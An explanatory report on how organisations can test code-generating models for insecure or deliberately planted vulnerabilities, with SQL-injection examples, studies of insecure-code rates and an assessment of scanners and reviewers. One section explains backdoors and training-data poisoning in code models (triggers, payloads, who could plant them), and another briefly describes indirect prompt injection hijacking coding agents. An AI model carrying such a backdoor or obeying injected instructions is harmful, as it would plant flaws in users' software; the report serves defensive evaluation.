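# Testing code-generating models for insecure or planted vulnerabilities before adoption

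## What can be wrong with the code a model writes?

A code model is a language model that people use to write, complete or change software. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, much of it source code from public repositories, until it can continue text plausibly. Given a half-finished file or a comment that describes a function, it produces the lines likely to come next. In June 2021 the code-hosting company GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that suggests code in the programmer's text editor, and similar tools soon followed. Most organisations that use a code model did not build it, yet its output ends up in their products. Some of them therefore run an acceptance test, a set of checks on a third party's model before anyone may use it. The intake team runs these checks and decides whether to adopt the model.

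What a team can examine depends on how it gets the model. An organisation may download the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and run the model on its own machines. The weights then stay fixed, and a tester can query the model without limit. But the infrastructure engineer Jake Gold argued in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent* (2026) that weights are more like a compiled program than source code, because nobody can tell from them what went into the training. If the organisation uses a vendor's API instead, it sends prompts to the vendor's servers and receives text back. It never holds the model, and the vendor can change it from one day to the next.

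Many organisations adopt a coding agent, whose model may run from downloaded weights or through an API. The agent sends the programmer's request and files to the model, receives code and commands, runs the commands on the programmer's machine and includes the results in its next request. Gold describes this as giving the model and the API provider arbitrary code execution on that computer. By contrast, a programmer who uses suggestions in an editor can read each one before accepting it.

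### One database lookup, written two ways

Take a web page on which someone types a customer's name and gets back that customer's e-mail address. The program has to put the name into a query in SQL, the language of most databases. A code model could return either of these lines of Python:

```python
# Version A: string concatenation
cursor.execute("SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

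# Version B: parameterised query
cursor.execute("SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

Type Smith, and both return Smith's address. Version A, however, glues the typed text into the query before the database receives it, so the database cannot tell the programmer's characters from the user's. Suppose a visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after the x closes the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command:

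```sql
SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row and the page returns every address in the table. This is called SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the reference entry on the flaw, describes an attack of the same form and another in which the typed text adds a second command that deletes the stored records.

In Version B, `%s` is a placeholder for the name, which is sent separately from the SQL command. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, explains that the developer defines all the SQL first and passes in the values later, so the database can always distinguish the two. Given the same hostile input, the database searches for a customer whose name is that entire string and finds no match.

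The visible difference can be even smaller. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* lists another variant that uses a parameter correctly, except that the programmer has put quotation marks around the `%s`. The database library adds its own, the two sets cancel, and the query is open to injection again. Ordinary functional tests may not reveal the problem either. Version A works when a tester enters Smith, but gives an error if the tester happens to try O'Reilly, because the apostrophe breaks the query.

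### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and how to look for them

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw in which SQL injection is number 89. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes weaknesses from vulnerabilities. A weakness is a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to do harm. An older explanation from MITRE (2009) describes a weakness as a general type of developer error, whatever the context, that may become a vulnerability once it is in deployed software where attackers can reach it. For example, Version A has the weakness even in a script that an administrator runs once over a fixed list of names, but there is no attacker to exploit it. The same code is a vulnerability on a public web page because attackers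 can reach it there.

Researchers often use "vulnerable" more loosely. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, an early and much-followed study of Copilot, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) called a program vulnerable if it definitely contained a catalogued weakness, without considering whether anyone could exploit it. That is sensible for short fragments of code, which are not part of a deployed system, but "vulnerable" is then a weaker claim than in a report on a live system.

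Counting weaknesses also takes care, because the catalogue is a tree that runs from abstract categories down to specific ones, and the same flaw can be counted once or several times. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a few lines of C that read the number of items in a shopping list and reserve memory for that many without checking the number. The lines fall under improper input validation (CWE-20), the narrower improper validation of a quantity (CWE-1284), excessive memory allocation (CWE-789) and uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400). A negative number also causes an arithmetic error (CWE-190).

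Testers mainly use static analyzers and exploit tests. A static analyzer looks for flaws in source code without running it. GitHub's CodeQL has a rule that flags Version A because data under a user's control reaches a database query without being adequately sanitized. Static analyzers work well for what Pearce and colleagues call "mechanical" bugs, but less well for weaknesses that can't be judged from the source code alone. They may also flag lines that no attacker could reach. An exploit test runs the generated program and attacks it. For the customer lookup, it would start the web page, submit the string with the stray quotation mark and check whether more than one address comes back. It covers only the attacks that its author thought to include.

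### Three explanations for the same bad line

If the model returns Version A, either instrument can show that this generation (one output for one prompt) is insecure, but not why the model wrote it.

The most ordinary explanation for insecure code is imitation. Programmers have published code that concatenates queries for decades, and a model trained on public code learns to do the same. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the training material as large-scale and largely uncurated, and Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, name vulnerable training data as a key contributor to insecure output. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Pearce and colleagues explain that Copilot's underlying model produces the most likely completion given what it saw in training, and that this need not be the best one. If most lookups in the training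 data concatenate their queries, the model is likely to do so too.

The published code that models train on has not necessarily been vetted. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) suggests that if nobody has ever modified a piece of code, few people may have used or tested it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that because developers train their models on similar material, the models share roughly the same flaws. An organisation that rejects one model for ordinary vulnerabilities may therefore find similar ones in the next.

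A less familiar explanation is drift, where the model writes Version B for one prompt and Version A for another, although the prompts differ only in something that should not matter. This also follows from predicting likely text. The prediction depends on everything in the prompt, so details irrelevant to the task can affect the quality of the code. For example, a comment in the style of a beginner's tutorial might make the model more likely to write code like that found in such tutorials.

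Drift looks much more sinister when the irrelevant detail is the customer. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) investigated such a pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. CrowdStrike lacked the information to establish a cause. It thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code, and suggested that political training might have given the model negative associations with certain names, which affected its code. That explanation is a conjecture, but it is enough to show that code can get worse for a particular customer without anyone intending it.

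The remaining explanation is that someone intended the vulnerability. Poisoning means tampering with training data or weights to change what a model later does. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker has chosen. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists variable names, fragments of code and words in comments as possible triggers; a file type, a customer's name or a coding style could also serve. The insecure code that the model then writes is called the payload. In the customer lookup, a backdoored model might write Version A when a certain company's name is at the top of the file, and Version B otherwise. Researchers have built models that behave this way.

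Two properties make a backdoor hard to find by chance. First, the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because otherwise the odd behaviour would make users suspicious (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology for this field). Second, the payload usually works. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) points out that poisoned code keeps its intended function and so passes test cases, as Version A does with Smith.

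Comparing many generations helps distinguish these explanations. Ordinary insecurity appears at some rate across all sorts of prompts, drift raises or lowers that rate depending on the context, and a backdoor changes it only when the trigger is present. This pattern doesn't establish intent, because drift can be large and a careful attacker could build a backdoor that raises the rate only modestly so that it passes for drift. Showing intent would require evidence from outside the outputs, such as the training data or the trainer's records.

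### Who could plant a flaw

Of the possible attackers, a contributor of training data needs the least access. Developers scrape code and text from many public sources, so anyone who can publish a repository has some chance of getting it into the training set. Vassilev and colleagues describe another method, which works on datasets that are lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the content they serve. Attackers can also target later stages of training, where developers may ask large numbers of people for examples and ratings. However, the contributor does not control the rest of the process. The developer's filters may discard the poisoned samples, and the contributor usually cannot test the finished model before its release.

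Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Whoever does it can alter the weights directly and check that a backdoor works before publishing the result. An attacker needs a model to start from, which open weights supply, and a way to get the altered version adopted, such as a public download site or a contract to adapt a model for a client. An intake team that believes it is testing a well-known developer's model may have a copy that someone else has altered.

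The vendor controls the data, the training and the weights, and an employee or intruder with the same access could do whatever the vendor could. A vendor that serves its model through an API does not need a backdoor in the weights, because it can inspect each request and answer differently depending on the country, the organisation or other metadata. Gold considers this trivial to set up. The results of testing downloaded weights therefore do not carry over to the same vendor's API. Conversely, server-side filters can distort tests of the model itself, so CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1's raw weights to avoid any filters on DeepSeek's servers. Gold uses models from two American vendors, Anthropic and OpenAI, in his coding agent. He bases that choice on their commercial self-interest and the American legal system, not on testing.

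Anyone who writes a document or web page that an agent reads while it works can also hijack the agent by hiding instructions in the text. Vassilev and colleagues classify this separately, as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker needs control over the material the model reads but not over the model itself. The attack can work on a model with no planted flaws, so searching the weights for such flaws will not detect it.

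### An average and a worst case

An intake team first wants to know how often the model will write insecure code in the organisation's ordinary work. Each prompt x has some probability p(x) of producing insecure code, and the answer is the average of p(x) over the prompts that the organisation's programmers actually send. A bank and a games studio send different prompts, so the same model can have a different average at each. The baseline rate is the share of insecure generations when no trigger is present. A team can estimate it by collecting typical prompts, running each one several times and counting the insecure results. To detect drift, the tester has to think of comparing averages for different parts of the work, such as prompts that mention a certain client and prompts that do not.

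The other question is whether p(x) jumps far above the baseline for any input that gives the model no legitimate reason to write insecure code. This excludes requests such as one for an example of SQL injection, which the model ought to provide. Answering the question means finding the highest value of p(x) over all the remaining inputs, but the tester cannot list them, because they include every file name, comment, customer and coding style the model might ever encounter.

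A good estimate of the average is almost no help here. Let p₀ be the baseline rate, p₁ the rate when the trigger is present, and q the share of prompts that contain the trigger. Then:

average = p₀ + q(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a model writes vulnerable code for 10% of ordinary prompts and for every prompt that contains a backdoor's trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor raises the average from 10% to 10.0009%, a change too small for any realistic test to measure. But q, the share of prompts that contain the trigger, depends on whose prompts are counted. If the trigger is one company's name, and that company's programmers put the name at the top of every file, then q is close to 1 for them and close to 0 for everyone else, including the company's own intake team if it tests the model on a public set of prompts.

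## How often do untampered models write insecure code?

Researchers have measured the baseline rate of insecure code since Copilot's first months, and their figures range from below 1% to almost 90%. Much of that spread comes from the tasks they chose and what they counted as a flaw. The studies treated the models as untampered and the flaws as unintentional, and did not look for backdoors.

### Copilot in 2021

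Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot in August 2021, when it was still a technical preview. They wrote 89 scenarios, each a short, unfinished program. The programs did not yet contain the flaw under study, but a programmer could easily introduce it while completing them. One scenario called for a web page that removes a visitor's e-mail address from a database, which could allow SQL injection if coded insecurely.

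For each scenario, the researchers requested 25 suggestions, though Copilot sometimes returned fewer distinct ones. They inserted each suggestion into the unfinished program, used a script to fix trivial faults such as a missing brace, and discarded programs that still failed to compile. They then used CodeQL to check each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, and manually reviewed the code CodeQL could not assess. They found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable.

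The largest part of the study used MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Seven did not suit the set-up, so the researchers wrote three scenarios for each of the other 18, 54 in all. Copilot produced 1,084 valid programs for these scenarios, and 477 (44%) contained the weakness being tested. The rate was 50% in C (258 of 513) and 38% in Python (219 of 571). Copilot offered the suggestion with its highest confidence score first, and that suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios (44%). A programmer who always accepted it would therefore have done no better than one who picked at random.

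Results varied widely between scenarios. In one C scenario, all 24 programs used newly allocated memory without checking that the allocation had succeeded. In a Python scenario about redirecting web requests for one approved domain, none of the 18 programs had the flaw being tested for. Because of this variation, replacing a few scenarios could change the 44% figure by several percentage points.

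Nor is 44% the rate in everyday work, because the researchers picked only tasks where a serious mistake was possible. For a given set of weaknesses,

rate in ordinary work = share of tasks where the mistake is possible × failure rate on those tasks

If one in twenty of a company's coding tasks leaves room for one of these 18 weaknesses, and the model fails on 44% of those tasks, its code will contain one of the weaknesses in 2.2% of all tasks. The real share depends on what the company builds. The study gave all 18 weaknesses equal weight, but a company that writes web applications in Python will encounter SQL injection often and C memory errors rarely.

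Other choices lowered the figure. CodeQL checked only for the intended weakness, so a login page that was safe from SQL injection but exposed its users' passwords would have counted as secure. Copilot sometimes assembled an SQL query unsafely but stopped before the line that would send it to the database, and the researchers counted that as secure too. They also did not check whether the programs did what the prompt asked, so a program that updated a record instead of deleting it could still pass.

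The 44% is best read as a stress-test result. Copilot made well-known mistakes nearly half the time when given an opening for them. The figure is still useful to an intake team, because the team can estimate how often such openings occur in its own work.

### Newer versions, and the people using them

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab et al., 2024) repeated Pearce and colleagues' Python scenarios with newer versions of Copilot. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from about 37% to 27%. This is probably a real improvement, but Pearce and colleagues had published all their scenarios and generated programs, so later models may have trained on them.

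A vulnerable suggestion does harm only if somebody accepts it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. An assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, the family of models behind Copilot, was available to 33 of the participants, and the other 14 worked without one. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

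Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect in *Lost at C*. They had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, using a data structure that requires careful memory management, and gave some of them a Codex-based assistant. The assisted students produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the others' rate.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues chose tasks that required a security decision, such as how to encrypt a message or build a database query, where a single bad suggestion can make the solution insecure. Students writing C already make many small memory-handling errors without help, which leaves less room for an assistant to make things worse. Chance may also have contributed, because the unassisted group had only 14 people and each one accounts for about seven percentage points of any result.

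Both studies are also dated in that their participants took suggestions a few lines at a time and could reject each one. A coding agent may write several files before anyone looks at them, so the rate at which the model itself writes insecure code matters more now than it did then.

### Working code and secure code in 2026

In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, published a study of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1. He gave them 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes. In CyberSecEval, models write short pieces of code. In SusVibes, they add a feature to an open-source project, and the feature's real implementation once contained a vulnerability. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that 83% to 95% of the models'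 answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw the task tested for.

That second range is in some doubt. *Capability Without Security*, a page on the study by its sponsor, Checkmarx, gives 24% to 36% as the share of *working* code that was secure. If so, the share of all answers that both worked and were secure is somewhere between 20% and 34%. Either way, most of the code that worked still had the flaw.

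Only 44% to 61% of the earlier generation's solutions were correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been tested on CyberSecEval in 2023, so Kabanov could compare generations on the same test. He concluded that security had not improved as quickly as functionality. In one of his tests, the model that was best at producing correct code came last for security.

Other results on SusVibes show an even wider gap. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark, which has 186 tasks from 100 projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet solved 11.8% of them both correctly and securely, and 79.3% of the agent solutions that passed the functional tests were insecure. Endor Labs, a security company, uses an extended version of the benchmark. In March 2026, the leaderboard in its *Is AI Coding Safe?* gave the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 a functional score of 84.4% and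 a security score of 7.8%. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 scored lower on function (62.6%) and higher on security (17.3%). These studies confirm each other less than they seem to, because they all draw on one collection of tasks, each included because a human programmer once wrote a vulnerable solution to it.

Checkmarx, which initiated and paid for Kabanov's study, sells tools that find flaws in code, so a finding that models need checking helps its business. According to Checkmarx, The Weather Report had full control over the choice of models and benchmarks, the analysis and the conclusions. Both benchmarks are public, so anyone who doubts the results can rerun them.

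Veracode has a similar commercial interest and far more control over its own study. It sells scanners, writes the test tasks, scores the answers with its own scanner and recommends its products in the results. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) tests models by having them complete functions described in comments. Each function can be completed securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not mention security. The 80 tasks cover four programming languages and four weaknesses, with five tasks for each pairing of language and weakness.

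In July, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported that almost all of the generated code compiled but only 56% of answers passed the security check. In October, Veracode (2026) reported that the average had risen to 62%, which it called the "first meaningful gain". Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, which the company called a record; the previous high was 68%.

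But 68% was only the best score in July. Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year before the new record. If the test still has 80 tasks, each is worth 1.25 points, so the best score has risen by about one task in a year. Anthropic's models have improved more. Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) lists six of them, all between 49% and 53%, so Opus 5.5 scores about 20 points higher than its predecessors of a year earlier.

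The six-point rise in the average is harder to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, noticed that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the addition of newer, stronger models could explain part of the gain. He also found that the October results average 50.4% across the four weaknesses and 52.9% across the four languages, well below the headline of 62%. The July figures have the same problem, since Veracode gave 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models, and no mixture of the two can average 56%. The headline and the breakdowns may cover different sets of models. Until Veracode explains its weighting, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

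The average also describes none of the four weaknesses well. In October the models passed 87% of tasks on weak cryptography and 84% on SQL injection. They passed only 18% on cross-site scripting, where a page displays a visitor's text in a way that lets it run as code in other people's browsers, and 13% on log injection, where an attacker forges a log entry by putting a line break in some input. Only the pass rate for cross-site scripting had changed by more than a point since July, when it was 15%. An organisation whose software mostly queries databases can expect very different results from one whose software mostly displays what its users type.

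### Code from real conversations

All of these tests start from tasks that researchers designed. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead studied code that ChatGPT users had requested. They used OpenGrep, a static analyzer, with 648 security rules to check the code in 82,843 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. About three-quarters of the conversations involved versions of GPT-3.5 and the rest GPT-4.

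The rates were mostly lower than in the designed tests. Of 970 conversations with SQL code, the rules flagged 61. The paper reports this as 3.93%, although 61 out of 970 is 6.3%. Weak cryptography was more common, at 54 of 264 conversations that used hash functions, or about 20%. About 11% of the Java samples that rebuilt objects from stored or transmitted data did so without checking the data, which can let an attacker run code. About 15% of the C and C++ samples called functions that can easily write past the end of a block of memory. Predictable random numbers are usually fine in programs that roll dice, because these rarely have a secret to protect. Of 3,032 conversations with code that used random numbers, only 17 used a predictable generator where an unpredictable one was needed.

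The study helps estimate the missing term in the formula above, the share of tasks where a mistake is possible. The 970 conversations with SQL make up 1.2% of conversations with code. The researchers therefore flagged SQL injection in fewer than one in a thousand conversations with code, though the rate among those with SQL was perhaps fifty to eighty times higher.

These figures are not a reliable estimate of the rate a company would see in its own code. People using ChatGPT in 2023 asked for different code than a team maintaining a payment system would, and the models are several generations old. The rules match patterns in the text, so they miss some flaws and flag some harmless lines. For example, the C rules flag a risky function even when the program has already checked the input's length. The programs were also short. C and C++ programs with memory errors averaged 106 lines, compared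 with 48 for those without, so the rate per program is likely to rise as models write longer programs.

Setting the three studies side by side shows how much the method matters:

| Share with the flaw | Pearce and colleagues, Copilot in 2021 | Veracode's October 2026 test, as Vonk reports it | Khanmohammadi and colleagues, conversations of 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 58% of programs | 16% of tasks | 4–6% of conversations with SQL |
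| Cross-site scripting | 19% of programs | 82% of tasks | – |
| Weak cryptography | – | 13% of tasks | 20% of conversations with hash functions |

Only repeated runs of the same test can show whether models are improving, because changing the test can affect results more than five years of progress. On cross-site scripting, the models of 2026 appear four times worse in Veracode's tests than the Copilot of 2021 did in those of Pearce and colleagues, though models have surely not deteriorated that much. Veracode used different tasks, languages and scoring. Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot the benefit of the doubt, for instance when it passed a visitor's name to a page template that might or might not make the name safe.

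### Why security has lagged behind function

Developers can easily check whether generated code works by running it against a set of tests, and they can use the results to compare models or as a reward in training. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that widely used coding benchmarks seldom check for security and that the usual measures concern correctness, performance and usability. In the customer lookup, both versions return Smith's address and earn the same reward, so this kind of training pushes a model towards code that works without favouring the parameterised query.

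Some flaws are also harder to avoid than others. A model can prevent SQL injection by using placeholders, a local pattern common in recent code. For log injection, Vonk argues, there is no single safe function to call, and the programmer has to trace the input through the whole application to see whether it reaches a log. This explanation fits the stalled results on log injection, but it fits cross-site scripting less well, because that flaw usually has a simple local fix and the models still failed more than four-fifths of those tasks. Errors by Veracode's scanner could account for some of those failures.

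Outdated coding practices in the training data may also contribute. Java scored 31% in October, compared with 57% to 64% for the other three languages, and Veracode suspects the models learned from a lot of older Java code.

Lack of knowledge explains little of the insecure code that models write. Kabanov found that the models could often name the right defence when he asked for it directly. In several cases he examined, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. The models also reproduced vulnerabilities that were public before their training. An intake team will therefore learn little about the security of a model's code by quizzing the model about SQL injection.

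### What the wording of the prompt changes

The surrounding code can change the rate a lot. In one of the 2021 scenarios, Copilot had to write code that checked whether a website's user was a moderator, and 11 of 22 programs contained a password or similar secret written into the code. In another scenario, the request was the same but the file already loaded the database password from settings kept outside the program, and only 1 of 22 programs had the flaw. Pearce and colleagues suggest that good practices tend to appear together in the training data. A simpler explanation is that Copilot no longer needed to invent a password.

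Models seem to write less insecure code when the requirements are clear, even if the prompt doesn't mention security. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, wrote 165 Python tasks covering 33 weaknesses and phrased each at four levels of clarity, from an expert's precise specification to a novice's vague and sometimes contradictory request. They kept the prompts at similar lengths and left out all security instructions. Insecure code became markedly more likely as the prompts became vaguer. The researchers attribute this to unsafe assumptions that models make when filling gaps in the requirements.

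But vagueness may not be the only cause. The prompts at the second-vaguest level left out details such as parameter validation and error handling. These are ordinary functional requirements, but a program that rejects malformed input also stops some attacks. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the effect of vagueness from the effect of losing such requirements. They removed one phrase at a time from 150 prompts and gave the shortened prompts to three open-weight models. Flaws were more common when the missing phrase had stated a condition or a qualification. For example, dropping "if the file is inside the user's folder" from a request removes a safeguard.

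Asking a model for secure code helps less than one might expect. Copilot had to "safely" list the contents of a folder in one 2021 scenario and "safely" unpack an archive in another. All 21 programs for the folder and all 7 for the archive were vulnerable. When Kabanov gave the four 2026 models a general instruction to follow security best practice, the share of answers that were both working and secure rose by only 1 to 8 percentage points on the SusVibes tasks.

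Giving the model more specific information may work better. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave five newer models 1,126 real requests, either unchanged or with one of three additions: an instruction to act as a security researcher, a warning that the code had a security issue, or a scanner's list of flaws in the earlier code. The scanner's list led to the least severe flaws for most models. The instruction to act as a security researcher had no consistent benefit.

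The experiment's score, however, averages the severity of the flaws found and ignores how many there are. A high-severity flaw counts as 5 and a low-severity flaw as 1, so code with one high-severity flaw and nine low-severity ones scores 1.4. If an instruction removed all nine low-severity flaws, the score would rise to 5 even though the code had improved. The experiment shows that wording changes the mix of flaws, but it cannot show how often the code is secure.

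More reasoning does not reliably make code more secure. Veracode reported a security pass rate of 56% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and 51% for others. It suggested that the reasoning acts as an internal code review, but the two groups contain different models, which may also differ in age and training. When Kabanov raised the reasoning effort of the same models, security did not improve and the number of working solutions fell by half.

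Making security a separate step helped most in his study. When he required the model to first write a threat model, a description of what an attacker might try and how the code should prevent it, the share of working and secure answers rose to between 43% and 49%. A security review after the code was written brought it to between 47% and 56%. The extra steps took four or five times as much computation, and about half of the tasks still ended without a secure, working answer.

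## How reliably do scanners and AI reviewers find flaws in generated code?

The measured rate of insecure code depends on the detector as well as the model. Pearce and colleagues mostly used CodeQL, Khanmohammadi and colleagues used OpenGrep, and Veracode used its own scanner. All such tools miss some flaws and raise some false alarms, so a team can trust its count only if it knows how often its tool makes each kind of error.

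A detector's sensitivity is the share of insecure programs it flags, and its specificity is the share of secure programs it leaves unflagged. Many studies instead report precision, the share of flagged programs that are insecure. Precision rises when more of the tested programs are insecure, even if the detector is no better, so it is easy to misread.

### How a static analyzer follows the customer's name

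The simplest static analyzers match patterns. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, describe two of them. Bandit turns a Python program into a tree of its syntax and runs a set of checks on the tree. Semgrep compares the program with rules that look much like code themselves. For the customer lookup, a rule might flag any call to `execute` that glues strings together with a plus sign. It would catch Version A and pass Version B. But a model could also write Version A in two steps:

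```python
query = "SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The call now contains only a variable, so the rule doesn't match, although the database receives the same text. The rule also raises false alarms, such as flagging Version A even in the administrator's script with its fixed list of names.

Data-flow analysis can handle both cases. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains that CodeQL first converts the source code into a database that includes graphs of how data moves through the program. A query then searches for a path from a source, where untrusted input enters, to a sink, where it could do harm. In the two-step version, the path runs from the web form to `name`, then to `query`, then to `execute`, so CodeQL raises an alert. The version with the fixed list of names has no untrusted source, so CodeQL raises no alert.

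The accuracy of the analysis depends on its lists of sources and sinks. If a company's programs reach the database through an in-house library that isn't on those lists, the analyzer can't identify the sink. Generated code often lacks a source instead, because it is only a fragment. If a function takes `name` as an argument and the web page that calls it isn't included, the code contains a sink but no source.

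Some fragments can't be analysed. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran a syntax check on 21,510 snippets that a classifier had labelled as C or C++, and 18,323 failed, though some of these were probably in another language.

Other flaws have no dangerous line to find. If the lookup page shows any customer's address to anyone who asks, every line may still be correct. The flaw is a missing permission check, and the analyzer has no information that one is needed. Accepting the same discount code twice is a similar flaw in a shop's business logic. Flaws spread over several files are also difficult to find, because a rule that examines one file at a time can't connect an unsafe value in one file with its use in another.

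### Static analyzers on generated code

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), human reviewers checked 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o, each for the one weakness its task targeted, and found it in 39%. Semgrep missed about 190 of the 420 flawed programs and flagged about 210 sound ones. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, it flagged 40% of the programs, close to the reviewers' total. CodeQL flagged only 20%.

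Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit together on code that three models wrote for three Python benchmarks. To decide which programs were really insecure, they used security tests for SecEvalPlus, attacks on the running application for BaxBench, and an AI judge for RiskyPy. The table shows their results for working programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, next to those for GPT-4o. The last column follows from the precision and recall in the two papers.

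| Detector | Code tested | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | GPT-4o (Firouzi and Ghafari) | 34% | 11% |
| Semgrep | GPT-4o (Firouzi and Ghafari) | 54% | 32% |
| Semgrep and Bandit | DeepSeek, SecEvalPlus (Lunghi and colleagues) | 4% | 2% |
| Semgrep and Bandit | DeepSeek, BaxBench (Lunghi and colleagues) | 32% | 36% |
| Semgrep and Bandit | DeepSeek, RiskyPy (Lunghi and colleagues) | 94% | 86% |

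The same scanners, on code from the same model, found from 4% to 94% of the insecure programs. The high figure is partly a result of task selection, because RiskyPy includes only tasks where Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution. On BaxBench, the flags were no use for telling which programs were exploitable, and the most common alert concerned a network setting that the task required. A team therefore can't assume that a scanner's published sensitivity holds for its own code.

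The evidence on false alarms is mixed, but it more consistently shows that scanners miss many vulnerabilities. *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* (Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi, 2024) found that static analyzers had high precision but detected only a small range of vulnerabilities. CodeQL's results on the GPT-4o programs fit that pattern better than Semgrep's.

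A clean scan is even weaker evidence of security if the same scanner helped to produce the code. Lunghi and colleagues also had models rewrite their programs in response to alerts. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons of analyzer-guided methods with the unguided model, but the AI judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two. An intake team should ask which scanners a vendor has used in training or filtering, and test with a different one.

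### Two scanners, two rankings

In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) compared static analyzers on C and C++ programs from ten older models. They wrote 84 prompts based on MITRE's catalogue and ran each one with ordinary instructions and again with instructions to write secure code. Across all the programs, only three types of weakness appeared in both CodeQL's results and those of Snyk Code, a commercial scanner. Another 33 types appeared only in CodeQL's results, and 10 only in Snyk Code's.

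CodeQL and Snyk Code also ranked the models differently. With ordinary instructions, CodeQL flagged 34% of the files from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the highest share among the ten models, while Snyk Code flagged none of them. CodeQL flagged the lowest share, 10%, for Llama 2, but Snyk Code found more types of weakness in Llama 2's code than in any other model's.

Much of this comes from what the tools look for. Most of CodeQL's alerts on Gemini's code were for programs that didn't check whether a function had succeeded, and Snyk Code reported no weakness of that type for any model. CodeQL also seems to give one finding several labels. For every model, its counts for four closely related file-path weaknesses are identical to one another, so the figure of 33 types is probably too high.

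CodeQL's low figure for Llama 2 may also be partly due to compilation failures. CodeQL can only analyse C and C++ files that compile, and Llama 2 was among the models with the most files that didn't. Shahid and colleagues still divided by all generated files, so a file that failed to compile counted as clean. Nobody checked the programs by hand, so we don't know which scanner was more accurate.

Even tools built to find a single kind of flaw can disagree widely. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four tools that look for regular expressions (patterns for matching text) that can freeze a program if an attacker supplies the right input. Out of 1,203 expressions, one tool flagged 568 and another flagged 16.

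### Exploit tests and human reviewers

An exploit test raises few false alarms, because a successful attack is evidence of a vulnerability. But it can count a broken program as secure. In one experiment by Lunghi and colleagues, every BaxBench application from two Qwen models failed its functional tests after repairs based on scanner alerts. The attacks then succeeded against none of them, because the repairs had changed the address on which the server listened and the attacks could no longer reach it. An exploit test should therefore count only programs that also pass their functional tests.

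Exploit tests also need to be checked. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) uses CWEval, a benchmark that supplies two working reference programs for each task, only one of which is secure. If the exploit test gives the same result for both, the test is faulty. Writing such a test takes skilled work for every task, but a team can then run it on thousands of generated programs with little extra effort.

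Human reviewers can notice a missing permission check because they can understand what a program is for. They agree most when the question is narrow. The reviewers for Firouzi and Ghafari looked for one named weakness in each program and reached a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experts, with seven and eight years' experience, whether each of 50 programs contained any exploitable vulnerability. The experts agreed on only 33 programs, and one called 30 secure while the other called 17 secure.

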